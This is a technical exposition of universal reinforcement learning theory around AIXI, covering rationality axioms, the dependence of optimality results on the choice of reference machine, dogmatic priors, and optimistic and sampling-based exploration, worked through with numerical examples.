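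The comparison with πₖ is valid for the plan that the agent makes at time k. But the agent in the theorem makes a new plan at every step, and since the best remaining rewards change at different rates, it may keep abandoning its earlier plans. A counterexample, which is again not from the paper, has two environments with equal weights. At each step k, starting from k = 2, the agent can wait or cash in, and cashing in ends all rewards:

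| Action at step k | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 2^(−k−1) | 2^(−k−1) |
| Cash in | 4 + 1/k + 2^(−k) | (1 − 1/k²) · 2^(−k) |

The best policy is to cash in at once in environment 1 and to wait forever in environment 2, where waiting earns 2^(−k) in total from step k. Cashing in at once has a shortfall of 0 in environment 1 and 1/k² in environment 2, so the premise holds. But cashing in one step later has a shortfall of less than 1/(4k²) in environment 1 and less than 1/(2k²) in environment 2, which is better on average, so the agent waits. At the next step waiting is better again for the same reason, so the agent never cashes in, and its skill in environment 1 tends to zero.

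The theorem is therefore false as stated for an agent that replans by relative reward, although it holds for each plan when the agent makes it. Hutter's version avoids the problem because it divides the remaining reward by the sum of the remaining discount factors. That sum is the same in every environment, so the agent has no reason to change its plan when it replans.

The premise matters even when replanning causes no trouble. Suppose action a gives a reward of 2^(−k) at step k in both environments, while action b gives nothing in environment 1 and twice as much as a in environment 2. Trying b once would reveal the true environment, but the agent would lose half of its remaining reward if that is environment 1. Until the agent tries b, no policy has a skill near 1 in both environments, however late it starts. An agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on environments 1 and 2 gets an average skill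 of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9 from always choosing a, but only 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 from trying b at once. Trying b later also gives less than 0.9, so the agent never tries it, and its skill stays at 1/2 forever if environment 2 is the true one.

If the rewards shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/k² instead of 2^(−k), the agent gives up only about 1/k of the remaining reward with a single trial at step k. The premise then holds, and the same agent tries b at step 15. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) say that only very particular classes of environments meet a premise of this kind, such as the ergodic Markov decision processes to which Hutter had applied it.

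Even where the premise holds, skill measures only how well the agent uses the opportunities it has left. An agent that has made an irreversible mistake can still have a skill of 1 if it makes the best of what remains. Sunehag and Hutter give the extreme example of an agent that destroys itself and is optimal from then on.

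## AIXI from four principles, and how much the reference machine decides

The 2011 axioms require an agent to have probabilities but don't restrict which ones. In their companion paper, Sunehag and Hutter add three more demands, which together determine the agent's starting beliefs once a universal Turing machine is chosen for measuring program lengths. They call this machine the reference machine. All the demands concern what the agent does, not how it works inside.

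### Four demands on behaviour

In the basic task, a hidden program on the reference machine produces a sequence of bits, which the agent sees one at a time. The agent names a program of its own, and that program's output is its prediction. If the agent names program i while program j is producing the sequence, it receives a reward R(i, j), which might be 1 if both programs print the same next bit and −1 if they don't.

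| Principle | Demand on the agent | What it contributes | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computability | Predict by naming a program | The hypotheses are programs | The task itself is undefined |
| Rationality | Choose consistently when the rewards change | A probability for every program | The agent could always name the same short program |
| Indifference | At the start, consider only program lengths and rewards | The starting probabilities | Any starting probabilities would do |
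| Time consistency | Keep a choice that new bits don't contradict | A rule for learning | The agent could replace its beliefs at any time |

An agent can name a program without believing that it is the true one. Suppose one program has probability 0.4 and prints 1 next, while two others have probability 0.3 each and print 0. If only the next bit matters, a rational agent names a program that prints 0, because 0 has a total probability of 0.6. The agent's choice therefore depends on the predictions of all the programs, weighted by their probabilities, as in Solomonoff's method.

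### Indifference needs a code

Sunehag and Hutter explain indifference with a closed box that contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. One way to describe the contents is a binary code whose first digit separates vegetables from fruit and whose second digit, if there is one, separates apples from oranges. An indifferent agent considers both values of each digit equally likely. Another way is an alphabet of three letters, one for each object, with all three letters equally likely:

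| Object | Binary code | Probability | Three-letter code | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrot | 0 | 1/2 | a | 1/3 |
| Apple | 10 | 1/4 | b | 1/3 |
| Orange | 11 | 1/4 | c | 1/3 |

The two codes can lead to different decisions because each makes the agent indifferent between a different set of alternatives. A bet with reward 3 for a carrot and −2 for a fruit has an expected reward of 3 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = 0.5 under the binary code, but 3 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = −1/3 under the three-letter code.

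A program is also a code word, because the reference machine reads it one bit at a time. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ), which is its weight in Solomonoff's universal prior M. Counting only the shortest program for each string gives weights that agree with M up to a constant factor.

The principle as stated in the table isn't quite enough for this result, because weights proportional to 4^(−ℓ) also depend only on length but favour short programs more strongly. The halving comes from Sunehag and Hutter's formal definition, which applies indifference to one binary choice at a time.

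### Learning by ruling things out

Suppose the agent with the binary code learns that the box contains a fruit. If it rules out the carrot and changes nothing else, the apple and the orange remain equally likely, with probability 1/2 each. An agent that moved to 3/4 and 1/4 would change its mind about some bets between apples and oranges, although the observation fits both equally well. A time-consistent agent can't make such changes, so it must keep the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses, which amounts to conditioning.

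The formal definition in the paper is too strict, however, because it ignores rewards in the cases that an observation rules out. In this invented example, the agent guesses two bits, thinks the first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and earns nothing for guesses other than these two:

| Guess | Reward if the first bit is 0 | Reward if the first bit is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

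The agent should guess 10, which is worth 1.5, rather than 11, which is worth 0.5. If the first bit is then 1, 10 is still possible, but 11 is now worth more. An agent that conditions will switch to 11, which violates the definition. The requirement should apply only when the competing guesses are worth the same in the cases that the observation rules out, as with the called-off bets on the horse races. With this restriction, conditioning does follow.

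### From predictions to AIXI

Sunehag and Hutter derive AIXI by extending the argument to acting. They replace computable sequences with computable environments and guesses with policies, so R(i, j) becomes the total reward of policy i in environment j. A rational agent maximises the weighted average of this reward over environments. Indifference about the bits of environment programs determines the weights, and time consistency requires the agent to drop the environments that its history contradicts.

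This derivation uses only deterministic environments, but Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that the resulting prior is identical to a mixture over environments that involve chance. An agent that is sure the world is deterministic therefore acts exactly like one that allows for chance.

Indifference does the most to narrow the rational agents down to AIXI, but it has no definite meaning until someone chooses a reference machine. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that they exclude bias only relative to that machine. Genewein and colleagues describe the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice" because algorithmic information theory motivates it. That theory can explain why shorter programs should get more weight, but not which machine to use when measuring their length.

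### Changing the machine for a predictor

The standard defence is that universal machines can imitate one another. If machine V can run U's programs after reading a 50-bit interpreter, V's prior gives every string at least 2^(−50) times the probability that U's prior gives it. A deterministic sequence with a 100-bit program on U then has a program of at most 150 bits on V. A predictor based on V therefore gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 150 times, compared with at most 100 times for a predictor based on U. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that specialists consider the choice of machine largely insignificant for this reason, and that their theorems hold for every universal machine.

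The constants can still be large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor that trains on data from one machine's prior and then predicts data from another's. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the two priors' weights for a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for ten bits. The predictor's guarantee keeps the same form, and the constants don't depend on the environment or on how long the predictor runs.

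No comparable theorem is possible for AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing machines on which AIXI behaves very badly.

### A prior that punishes disobedience

Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy π, such as "always pull lever A", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment that generates percepts exactly as ξ does while the agent follows π. As soon as the agent deviates from π, it goes to hell, as in Hutter's earlier example, and gets no more rewards. Rewards and values both lie between 0 and 1.

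The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. With ε = 1/32, the weights are 1/2 and 1/64. As long as the agent follows π, both components assign the same probability to every percept, so nothing the agent sees can change the 32 to 1 ratio of their weights.

Suppose that lever A gives a reward of 0.1 at every pull and B would give 1. After enough pulls, the expected reward from A under ξ is about 0.1. ξ assigns probability 32/33 to hell if the agent switches to B, so switching is worth at most 1/33, or about 0.03, even if B otherwise gives the highest possible reward. The agent therefore keeps pulling A and never discovers that B gives ten times the reward.

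In general, the agent follows π after any history at which π's expected value under ξ is greater than ε. It deviates only when continuing with π has almost no expected value.

The dogmatic prior still satisfies dominance, because it contains all of ξ at a weight of 1/64. Dominance sets a minimum weight for each hypothesis but no maximum, so a single threatening environment can have nearly all the weight. The corresponding machine is also universal, and by Leike and Hutter's estimate it needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, here five, to run programs written for the ordinary machine. The agent therefore meets all four principles relative to this machine.

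Leike and Hutter can bring AIXI's value as close as they like to that of any computable policy, in every environment at once, by making ε small enough. If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a universal machine on which that policy is the only optimal one. Prediction theorists trust conclusions that hold for all universal machines, but no advice to an agent with a finite lifetime meets that standard, not even advice about its first action.

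Leike and Hutter also constructed a machine on which every policy is optimal for an agent that lives for m steps. With two actions, each program starts with m extra bits, and the machine swaps the actions at step k if the kth extra bit is 1. Each extra bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and affects only one step, so the agent can't predict the next swap from earlier percepts and expects the same future whatever it does. This machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and Leike and Hutter consider it unnatural, as they do the dogmatic machine.

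### Why predictors recover and agents may not

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guesses. Suppose it assigns probability 32/33 to the hypothesis that a long run of ones will change to zeros at step 1,000. If another 1 appears at step 1,000, that bit rules out the hypothesis, and the predictor has made one bad forecast.

The dogmatic agent learns what reward A gives, but its mistake lasts because it concerns an action the agent never tries. Laurent Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), had already attributed the difficulty of proving AIXI optimal to AIXI being active, whereas a predictor is passive.

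The problem can arise even when the agent's actions are predictions. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for every bit it guesses correctly and 0 for every other bit, and π is a policy that gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin. It follows π because it considers it very likely that deviating would end all its rewards, even though its guesses have no influence on the sequence.

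AIXI succeeds at this task if it cares only about the next reward. Once it has learned to recognise when π is about to guess wrongly, it expects almost no reward from following π at that step, so it risks almost nothing by guessing differently. An agent with a longer horizon would risk all the later rewards that π earns.

A milder version of the problem affects AIXI on every universal machine. Orseau called it the "good enough effect", and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* contains a short proof. In one environment, action b always gives a reward of 1/2, while action a starts a detour with no reward. The detours get longer over time, and each takes up nearly all of the future that the agent cares about.

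If AIXI took such detours infinitely often, it would expect almost no reward at the start of late ones, because on any machine its estimate of its own value converges to the true value. But it always gives this environment at least its initial weight w, and choosing b forever would earn 1/2 there, so it must estimate the best policy's value to be at least w/2. This is a contradiction, so AIXI stops exploring at some step.

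Another computable environment looks the same up to that step, but afterwards action a leads to a reward of 1. AIXI keeps choosing b there and falls short of the optimum by 1/2 forever. A better reference machine may make AIXI explore longer, but it can't remove the effect.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal holds for every reference machine, so these objections don't affect it. But Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is also Pareto optimal if the class of environments includes all computable ones.

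The earlier example with two levers shows why. Exactly one lever was good, and "always pull A" was not Pareto optimal, because pulling A and switching after a 0 does as well if A is good and better if B is. Now add an environment in which the first pull of A pays 0, a second pull of A pays 1, and switching to B pays 0:

| Policy | Total if A is good | Total if B is good | Total in the added environment |
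| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always pull A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pull A, switch after a 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Neither policy now beats the other in every environment. The general proof adds an environment in the same way. If another policy does better than π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever after π's action and 0 forever after any other. The other policy does worse than π there, so it can't be at least as good as π in every environment.

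The added environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so Pareto optimality fails to rule out any policy even in much smaller classes than the one AIXI uses.

### The Legg-Hutter score on another machine

The Legg-Hutter score of a policy is its value under a universal mixture. Both AIXI and the score depend on a reference machine, so a bad choice can make the agent perform badly or make the score misleading. If we fix the machine used for the score, AIXI on a suitably dogmatic machine scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. An agent reaches that minimum by minimising expected reward, which is as hard as maximising it because the two tasks differ only in the sign of the rewards.

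If we hold AIXI fixed instead, we can choose the universal mixture used for scoring so that AIXI scores badly. We define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI takes, and 1 forever otherwise. If the mixture gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

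Conversely, any computable policy gets almost the highest possible score on some machine. Leike and Hutter's example is the policy of doing nothing.

Even on a fixed reference machine, a computable agent can score almost as high as AIXI, which is not computable. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps make up less than 1% of the total. An agent that follows a table of AIXI's responses to every history of up to 44 steps therefore scores within 0.01 of AIXI, whatever it does afterwards. The table would be enormous, but it is computable because it is finite.

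Since Hutter's theorem about learning to succeed doesn't cover all computable environments either, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the reference machine. They describe AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, although they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard. The continuum on which Genewein and colleagues place human ability, superintelligence and AIXI also depends on the machine, so the same agents may rank differently under different machines.

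### The search for a natural machine

One objection is that nobody would build an agent on a machine designed to threaten it. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has yet found a definition of "natural" that settles which machines qualify. In 2010, Markus Müller considered moving at random between universal machines, with a move more probable if the interpreter is shorter. The long-run share of time spent on each machine would have given a neutral weighting of all machines, but Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists.

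A simpler proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. But this only moves the choice to the standard machine, and it excludes less than one might hope. The dogmatic machine for "always pull A" can imitate the ordinary machine with an interpreter of about five bits. In the other direction, the interpreter needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, π and ε, all of which may be short. A limit on interpreter length therefore mainly excludes dogmas that involve complicated policies or very small values of ε.

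### Averaging over machines

If no single machine is right, one could use several. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show how to combine machines U, V and W in one prior. A program begins with a short label that selects one of the machines, and that machine runs the rest. The combined prior dominates each machine's own prior, and a predictor that uses it loses only the few bits needed to select the best machine.

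That is a good reply for prediction, but the benefit doesn't carry over to acting. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two machines, one dogmatic about always pulling A and the other about always pulling B, again with ε = 1/32. The threats cancel at the first step because each lever leads to hell with the same probability. If the agent pulls A and gets 0.1, this refutes the threat against leaving B. The threat against leaving A remains, now with 16 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Switching to B is then worth at most 1/17, or about 0.06, so the agent stays with A once it expects about 0.1 from it.

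*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) goes further and averages over all universal machines. A "hyperprior" gives each machine a weight, and machines that predict badly lose weight as the predictor sees a dataset of separate sequences, so the choice of machine depends partly on the data. If the machine that generated the data has a hyperprior weight of 2^(−20), the method's total excess loss is less than 20 bits, which over 1,000 sequences is less than 0.02 bits per sequence.

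The hyperprior is itself a choice, however, and Young proves that averaging doesn't change the range of possible priors. An average of universal priors is again a universal prior, since it still gives every computable hypothesis some weight. Conversely, every universal prior is such an average. If one subtracts a small enough share of it for the other machines, the rest is still a universal prior, and the hyperprior can give that prior nearly all of its weight. So averaging can still produce any bad prior, through a hyperprior that concentrates on a bad machine.

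Leike and Hutter built the dogmatic prior using a closely related fact, that mixing a universal prior with any computable environment gives another universal prior. Young's guarantees cover only prediction, and Young points out that they can hold even when an agent's decisions are arbitrarily poor.

### What a rival predictor already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues also have a more ambitious reply, which is to measure program lengths on a machine that can look up any information the predictor can already reach. This information, written q, might include everything on a computer or available for it to download. The text of *Hamlet* needs a long program on a bare machine, but only a one-line command on a machine with internet access. If a better programming language is available, q can contain an interpreter for it, so the original choice of machine matters less.

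Let M^q be the universal prior on this machine. Using it to predict is called oracle Solomonoff induction, because q plays the part of an oracle that the programs can consult. The theorem compares M^q with a rival predictor whose code is p, on the same data x. A predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gives to x, so a predictor that gives every bit a probability of 1/2 loses one bit per step. The regret of M^q is its loss minus the rival's, and up to a constant,

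regret ≤ log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)),

where M^(p,q) can look things up in both p and q. The right-hand side measures how much the rival's code would have helped to predict the data. For example, if M^q gives the data a probability of 2^(−1000), and access to the rival's code raises this to 2^(−300), the code contains 700 bits of information about the data. The rival can then win by at most about 700 bits.

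The proof uses dominance twice. A universal machine with access to p can run the rival, so M^p(x) is at least a constant times the probability that the rival assigns to x. A program with access to both p and q need not use q, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least another constant times M^p(x). Dividing by M^q(x) and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

An older bound limits the regret by the length of the rival's shortest description given q. The new bound is tighter when the rival's code includes a million random bits, which lengthen the code without improving its predictions.

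A second theorem shows that an informative rival is hard to obtain. If a program of r bits generates the rival's code using only q and coin flips, the code contains on average at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what q provides. A rival whose code contained next year's sports results could win by a large margin, but no short program can produce those results from information available now. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore claim only that no predictor within our reach would do much better, which doesn't require assuming that the world is simple.

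This answers much of the objection for predictors that state probabilities, but not for those that must guess a single bit. Suppose the loss is the number of wrong guesses, and an adversary always picks the bit that M^q considers less likely. A predictor that follows M^q is wrong every time. At least one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time, and neither contains information about the data, so the bound fails. With logarithmic loss, a predictor can hedge by giving both bits a probability near 1/2. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a modified bound may hold for other losses, but leave this open.

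Choosing actions raises a further difficulty, because the theorem compares two predictors on the same data, whereas two policies usually produce different data. The agent that always pulls A may predict its own rewards as well as any rival could, and still receive a tenth of what the rival receives from B.

### Replies that cover acting

In *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world*, Sunehag and Hutter (2014) concede that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary and propose learning one that suits the agent's environment. They treat Ockham's razor as an instruction instead of a claim about the world, and look for a machine on which good programs are short. This reply does concern acting, but a learned machine can reflect only what the agent has experienced, and a badly chosen first machine may keep the agent from the experience it needs to learn a better one.

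Other proposals let someone else choose some of the agent's actions. In the forum discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter suggests a long learning phase in which a human operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try different actions. In the lever example, one forced pull of B would refute the threat of hell. But a fixed learning phase isn't a complete solution, because another dogmatic prior could predict hell only for deviations after the phase ends.

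In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent keeps occasionally handing control to mentors, but the expected share of steps it spends exploring this way shrinks towards zero. Its guarantee still depends on the prior weight of the true environment, which depends on the reference machine. An agent without a mentor has to explore by itself, and the 2011 axioms allow this only when it expects to gain from exploring.

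## Looser axioms that permit exploration, since 2012

A strictly rational agent explores only while the information it expects to gain is worth more than the reward it gives up, so it may stop exploring early. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, ...

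On a scale where getting a reward of 1 forever has the value 1, trying action 1 at step 0 and keeping to it only if it yields a reward is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent has a reason to explore. Suppose instead that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will ever yield a reward falls to 1/103. Another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 8 is enough to stop it from ever trying again. If action 1 starts to yield a reward at step 1,000, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on.

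Given its beliefs, this agent makes no mistake. But Sunehag and Hutter point out that the strict axioms suit an agent that can plan its whole life at the start, which no practical agent can do. With a discount factor of 0.99999, rewards matter for about 100,000 steps, and simulating that many steps before every action is infeasible. A program that learns PacMan may therefore plan only to the end of the current game, although its designers care about its score over a thousand games. It then has no reason to try anything that would raise its score only in later games.

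Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, proposed an agent that acts on the most favourable hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. In 2015 they added axioms under which this agent counts as rational in a weaker sense.

### Accepting both sides of a bet

The 2011 axioms mainly restrict which bets an agent accepts. The 2015 axioms restrict which bets it rejects:

1. Disjoint completeness: the agent either accepts or rejects each bet, and never both.
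2. Optimism: if it rejects x, it doesn't reject −x.
3. Adding: if it rejects x and y, it rejects λx + γy for all positive λ and γ.
4. Sure losses: it rejects every bet that loses in every outcome.

The second axiom replaces symmetry. A weakly rational agent may accept both sides of a bet, but it can't reject both. For example, it may accept both (2, −3) and (−3, 2), which the 2011 axioms forbid because the two bets add up to a sure loss.

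Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent has a set P of probability distributions. It accepts a bet if the expected reward is positive under at least one distribution in P, and rejects it if the expected reward is negative under all of them. For example, suppose P contains every distribution that gives outcome 1 a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent accepts (2, −3) because its expected reward is 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.5 when outcome 1 has probability 0.7. It also accepts (−3, 2), because the expected reward is 0.5 when outcome 1 has probability 0.3.

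The proof again uses the geometry of cones:

1. By the adding axiom, the rejected bets form a convex cone. The optimism axiom keeps this cone from filling the whole space.
2. Apart from its boundary, a convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces whose edges pass through the origin. Each half-space has an arrow p at right angles to its edge, with Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0 for every rejected bet x. P is the set of these arrows.
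3. No entry of p can be negative. If pᵢ were negative, a bet that loses 1 in outcome i and a tiny amount in every other outcome would make the sum positive, although the agent must reject that bet. Each arrow can therefore be scaled into a probability distribution.
4. A bet with a positive sum for some p lies outside the cone, so the agent accepts it. A bet with a negative sum for every p lies strictly inside, so the agent rejects it.

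Under the 2011 axioms, the rejected bets fill a half-space, so only one distribution p is compatible with them, whereas a narrower cone of rejected bets is compatible with many. The theorem's further claim that P never needs more members than there are outcomes is true for two outcomes, where the two ends of a range are enough. It is false for three, because P can be a disc, which no three distributions can replace.

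An agent that accepts both (2, −3) and (−3, 2) seems open to a Dutch book, because the two bets together lose 1 whatever happens. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent makes one choice at a time and doesn't hold several bets together. This defence works if the agent sees the result of the first bet before the next offer, but it fails if a bookmaker can sell the agent the second bet while the first is still open.

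### Caution, optimism and information

Economists had already studied sets of distributions, usually to explain caution. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for someone who judges each option by its least favourable distribution. Swapping the roles of acceptance and rejection in the 2015 axioms gives a similar rule, under which the agent accepts a bet only if every distribution in P favours it. A cautious agent with the range from 0.3 to 0.7 refuses both (2, −3) and (−3, 2).

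Such an agent loses no information by being cautious if it can observe the outcome whatever it does. Somebody who declines to bet on a horse race still learns which horse won. But an agent can learn a lever's reward only by pulling it. If a cautious agent refuses an unfamiliar lever because the reward might be low, it learns nothing about the lever, so its set of distributions stays as wide as before and it refuses again next time. An optimistic agent pulls the lever and either gets the high reward or finds evidence against the distribution that predicted it.

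Three options with uncertain expected rewards, adapted from Sunehag and Hutter, separate the rules:

| Option | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.525 |

The cautious agent picks B. So does a strictly rational agent that considers all values in each range equally likely and cares only about this choice. The optimist picks C. None of them picks A, which is worse than B even in the best case.

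The axioms permit the optimist's choice here but don't require it. Sunehag and Hutter call x at least as good as y if the agent accepts x − y, or if x − y lies on the boundary of what it accepts. This holds as long as x does at least as well as y under some distribution in P. The cautious agent's choice also passes this test, because it does at least as well as any rival under the distribution that is worst for that rival. So the axioms rule out choosing A over B but leave the agent free to choose between B and C, and making it optimistic is a further decision by the designer.

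For a whole task, the optimist has a finite set Ξ of environments or mixtures. At each step, given the history h, it finds the policy π and the member ξ of Ξ that together give the highest value V(π, ξ, h), and takes that policy's next action. If the members of Ξ are mixtures like AIXI's, the agent is optimistic AIXI.

### A walk along a line

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the difference with six states in a row. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0, and can move one state left or right at each step. The four states in the middle have a reward of −1. In one world the right end pays +1 at every step, and in the other it pays −1. (The printed example swaps the two worlds at one point.)

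In the +1 world, the walk costs 1 + γ + γ² + γ³, and the agent then earns 1 forever. The total is (2γ⁴ − 1)/(1 − γ), which is positive if γ is above about 0.841. In the −1 world, the best the agent can do after reaching the right end is to turn round. It then has nine rewards of −1 before it is back at the start, a total of −(1 − γ⁹)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 this gives:

| Plan | Right end pays +1 | Right end pays −1 | Average |
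| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at the left end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk, and return if the right end pays −1 | 3.12 | −6.13 | −1.50 |

A Bayes-optimal agent that gives both worlds equal weight stays where it is. It sets out only if 2γ⁴ + γ⁹ > 2, which means γ must be above about 0.929. If γ is between 0.841 and 0.929, the agent never learns which world it is in, and in the +1 world it remains suboptimal forever. The optimist values setting out at 3.12 and staying at 0, so it sets out. In the −1 world it loses 6.13 by doing so, about twice what it gains in the +1 world, but afterwards it acts optimally in both.

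Changing the prior can also make the Bayes-optimal agent explore. Suppose the agent divides its belief equally among the two original worlds and an extra one in which the right end gives a reward of 3. At γ = 0.9, the walk then has an expected value of about 4.4, so the agent takes it. Even if the extra world is fictional, it is useful because it raises the mixture's value above the best value in the real world.

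### When optimism leads to optimal behaviour

The extra world is an instance of a general theorem. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the value of a Bayes-optimal agent approaches the best possible value from its current history if its mixture dominates the true environment and if, from some time on, the best value under the mixture is at least the best value in the true environment. Dominance implies that the mixture's predictions for the agent's own policy converge to the truth, so the agent eventually earns about what it expects. Since it expects at least the best possible value, what it earns must be close to that value.

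The second condition fails for the agent that stays at the left end, which expects 0 in a world where it could have 3.12. The theorem's conditions are easier to satisfy for an optimist with a finite set of mixtures. Every mixture must still dominate the truth, but at each time only one needs a high enough value, and it needn't always be the same one.

Sunehag and Hutter suggest using this optimism with AIXI's reference machine. A designer can pick several universal machines that seem natural and let the agent use the highest value that any of them gives. Suppose an agent has two dogmatic priors, one with a threat against leaving lever A and the other with a threat against leaving lever B. If the agent averages over them, it can get stuck on A. An optimist can avoid this. Once a pull of A has refuted the threat against leaving B, the prior containing that threat reduces to an ordinary mixture.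 The optimist then ignores the remaining threat and tries B as soon as the ordinary mixture gives B a higher value than A. But taking the highest value doesn't help if every machine on the list is dogmatic about the same lever, and Sunehag and Hutter claim only that their method alleviates the problem of choosing a machine.

Stronger results hold if the agent has a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment with the highest attainable value, follows the best policy for it, and crosses out any environment that its percepts contradict. Because the list is finite, the agent eventually stops crossing out environments. From then on, its chosen environment predicts every percept correctly, so the agent earns the value it expects. This value is at least the best attainable in the true environment, because the true environment is still on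 the list.

The number of poor steps before then has a limit. Call a step poor if the agent's value at that step is more than ε below the best possible value. The agent has at most

K · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

poor steps, where K is the number of times that it crosses something out. With 10 environments K is at most 9, and for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 the bound is 9 × 46.05, or about 415 steps. (The highest possible value is 10 here, so the tolerance is 1% of it.) The reason is that rewards more than about 44 steps away add up to less than 0.1. If the chosen environment makes no false prediction in the next 44 steps, the agent gets what it expected apart from that remainder. A poor step can therefore occur only shortly before a contradiction.

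The limit grows in proportion to the number of environments, and the optimist may actually do that badly. In the opening example, where action 1 starts to give reward at an unknown step, suppose the list contains every starting step up to 1,000 and the last one is true. At step 0, the most favourable hypothesis is that action 1 already gives reward. When it doesn't, the most favourable one left is that the reward starts at step 1, and so on. The optimist tries action 1 a thousand times in a row and earns nothing, while an agent that had given up would have earned 1/2 each time.

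When environments involve chance, the percepts may never rule out a false one. The agent therefore drops an environment once the history's probability under it falls below a fraction z of the highest probability under any remaining environment. With n environments, the agent keeps the true one with probability at least 1 − z(n − 1), which is 99.1% for z = 0.001 and n = 10. If it does keep the true one, its value converges to the best possible. A smaller z lowers the risk of dropping the true environment but keeps false ones for longer.

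For infinite lists, Sunehag and Hutter add environments one at a time, whenever the number of steps at which the current hypotheses disagree is within a budget. They prove that in deterministic environments the share of wrong actions can be made to shrink to zero, but only for an agent that values only the next reward. A tighter budget leads to fewer mistakes in the long run but delays adding the true environment to the current hypotheses. For environments that involve chance, they could not guarantee that the share of wrong actions shrinks, because each added environment might cause a long stretch of disagreement.

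### Laws instead of whole environments

A limit that grows in proportion to the number of environments is useless when there are millions of them. No agent can do better in general, because the environments might differ only in which password they accept, and the agent might have to try every password. But many environments share parts, so Sunehag and Hutter describe environments by laws. A law uses the history and the latest action to predict some features of the next percept, and makes no prediction about the rest. A set of laws defines an environment if the laws together predict every feature in every situation and their predictions never conflict.

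In their example, the percept is an unchanging list of m binary features. There are 2^m such environments but only 2m laws, two for each feature. The limit on poor steps depends on how many laws the agent can refute. For m = 20, 20 of the 40 laws are true, so K is at most 20, and with the same γ and ε the agent has at most about 920 poor steps. Counting the 1,048,576 environments one by one would give a limit of about 48 million.

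Twenty levers, each of which either always gives a reward or never does, have the same structure. If pulling lever 7 gives no reward, this refutes the law that lever 7 gives a reward and rules out half of the remaining environments. Password guessing lacks this structure because a wrong guess rules out only one password. Each environment therefore needs its own law, and the limit doesn't improve.

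### Sampling a hypothesis and other ways to explore

Optimism is one of several ways to keep an agent exploring. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies another, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between two treatments. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future, and then draws again. For γ = 0.9, this takes 44 steps if the agent ignores the last 1%.

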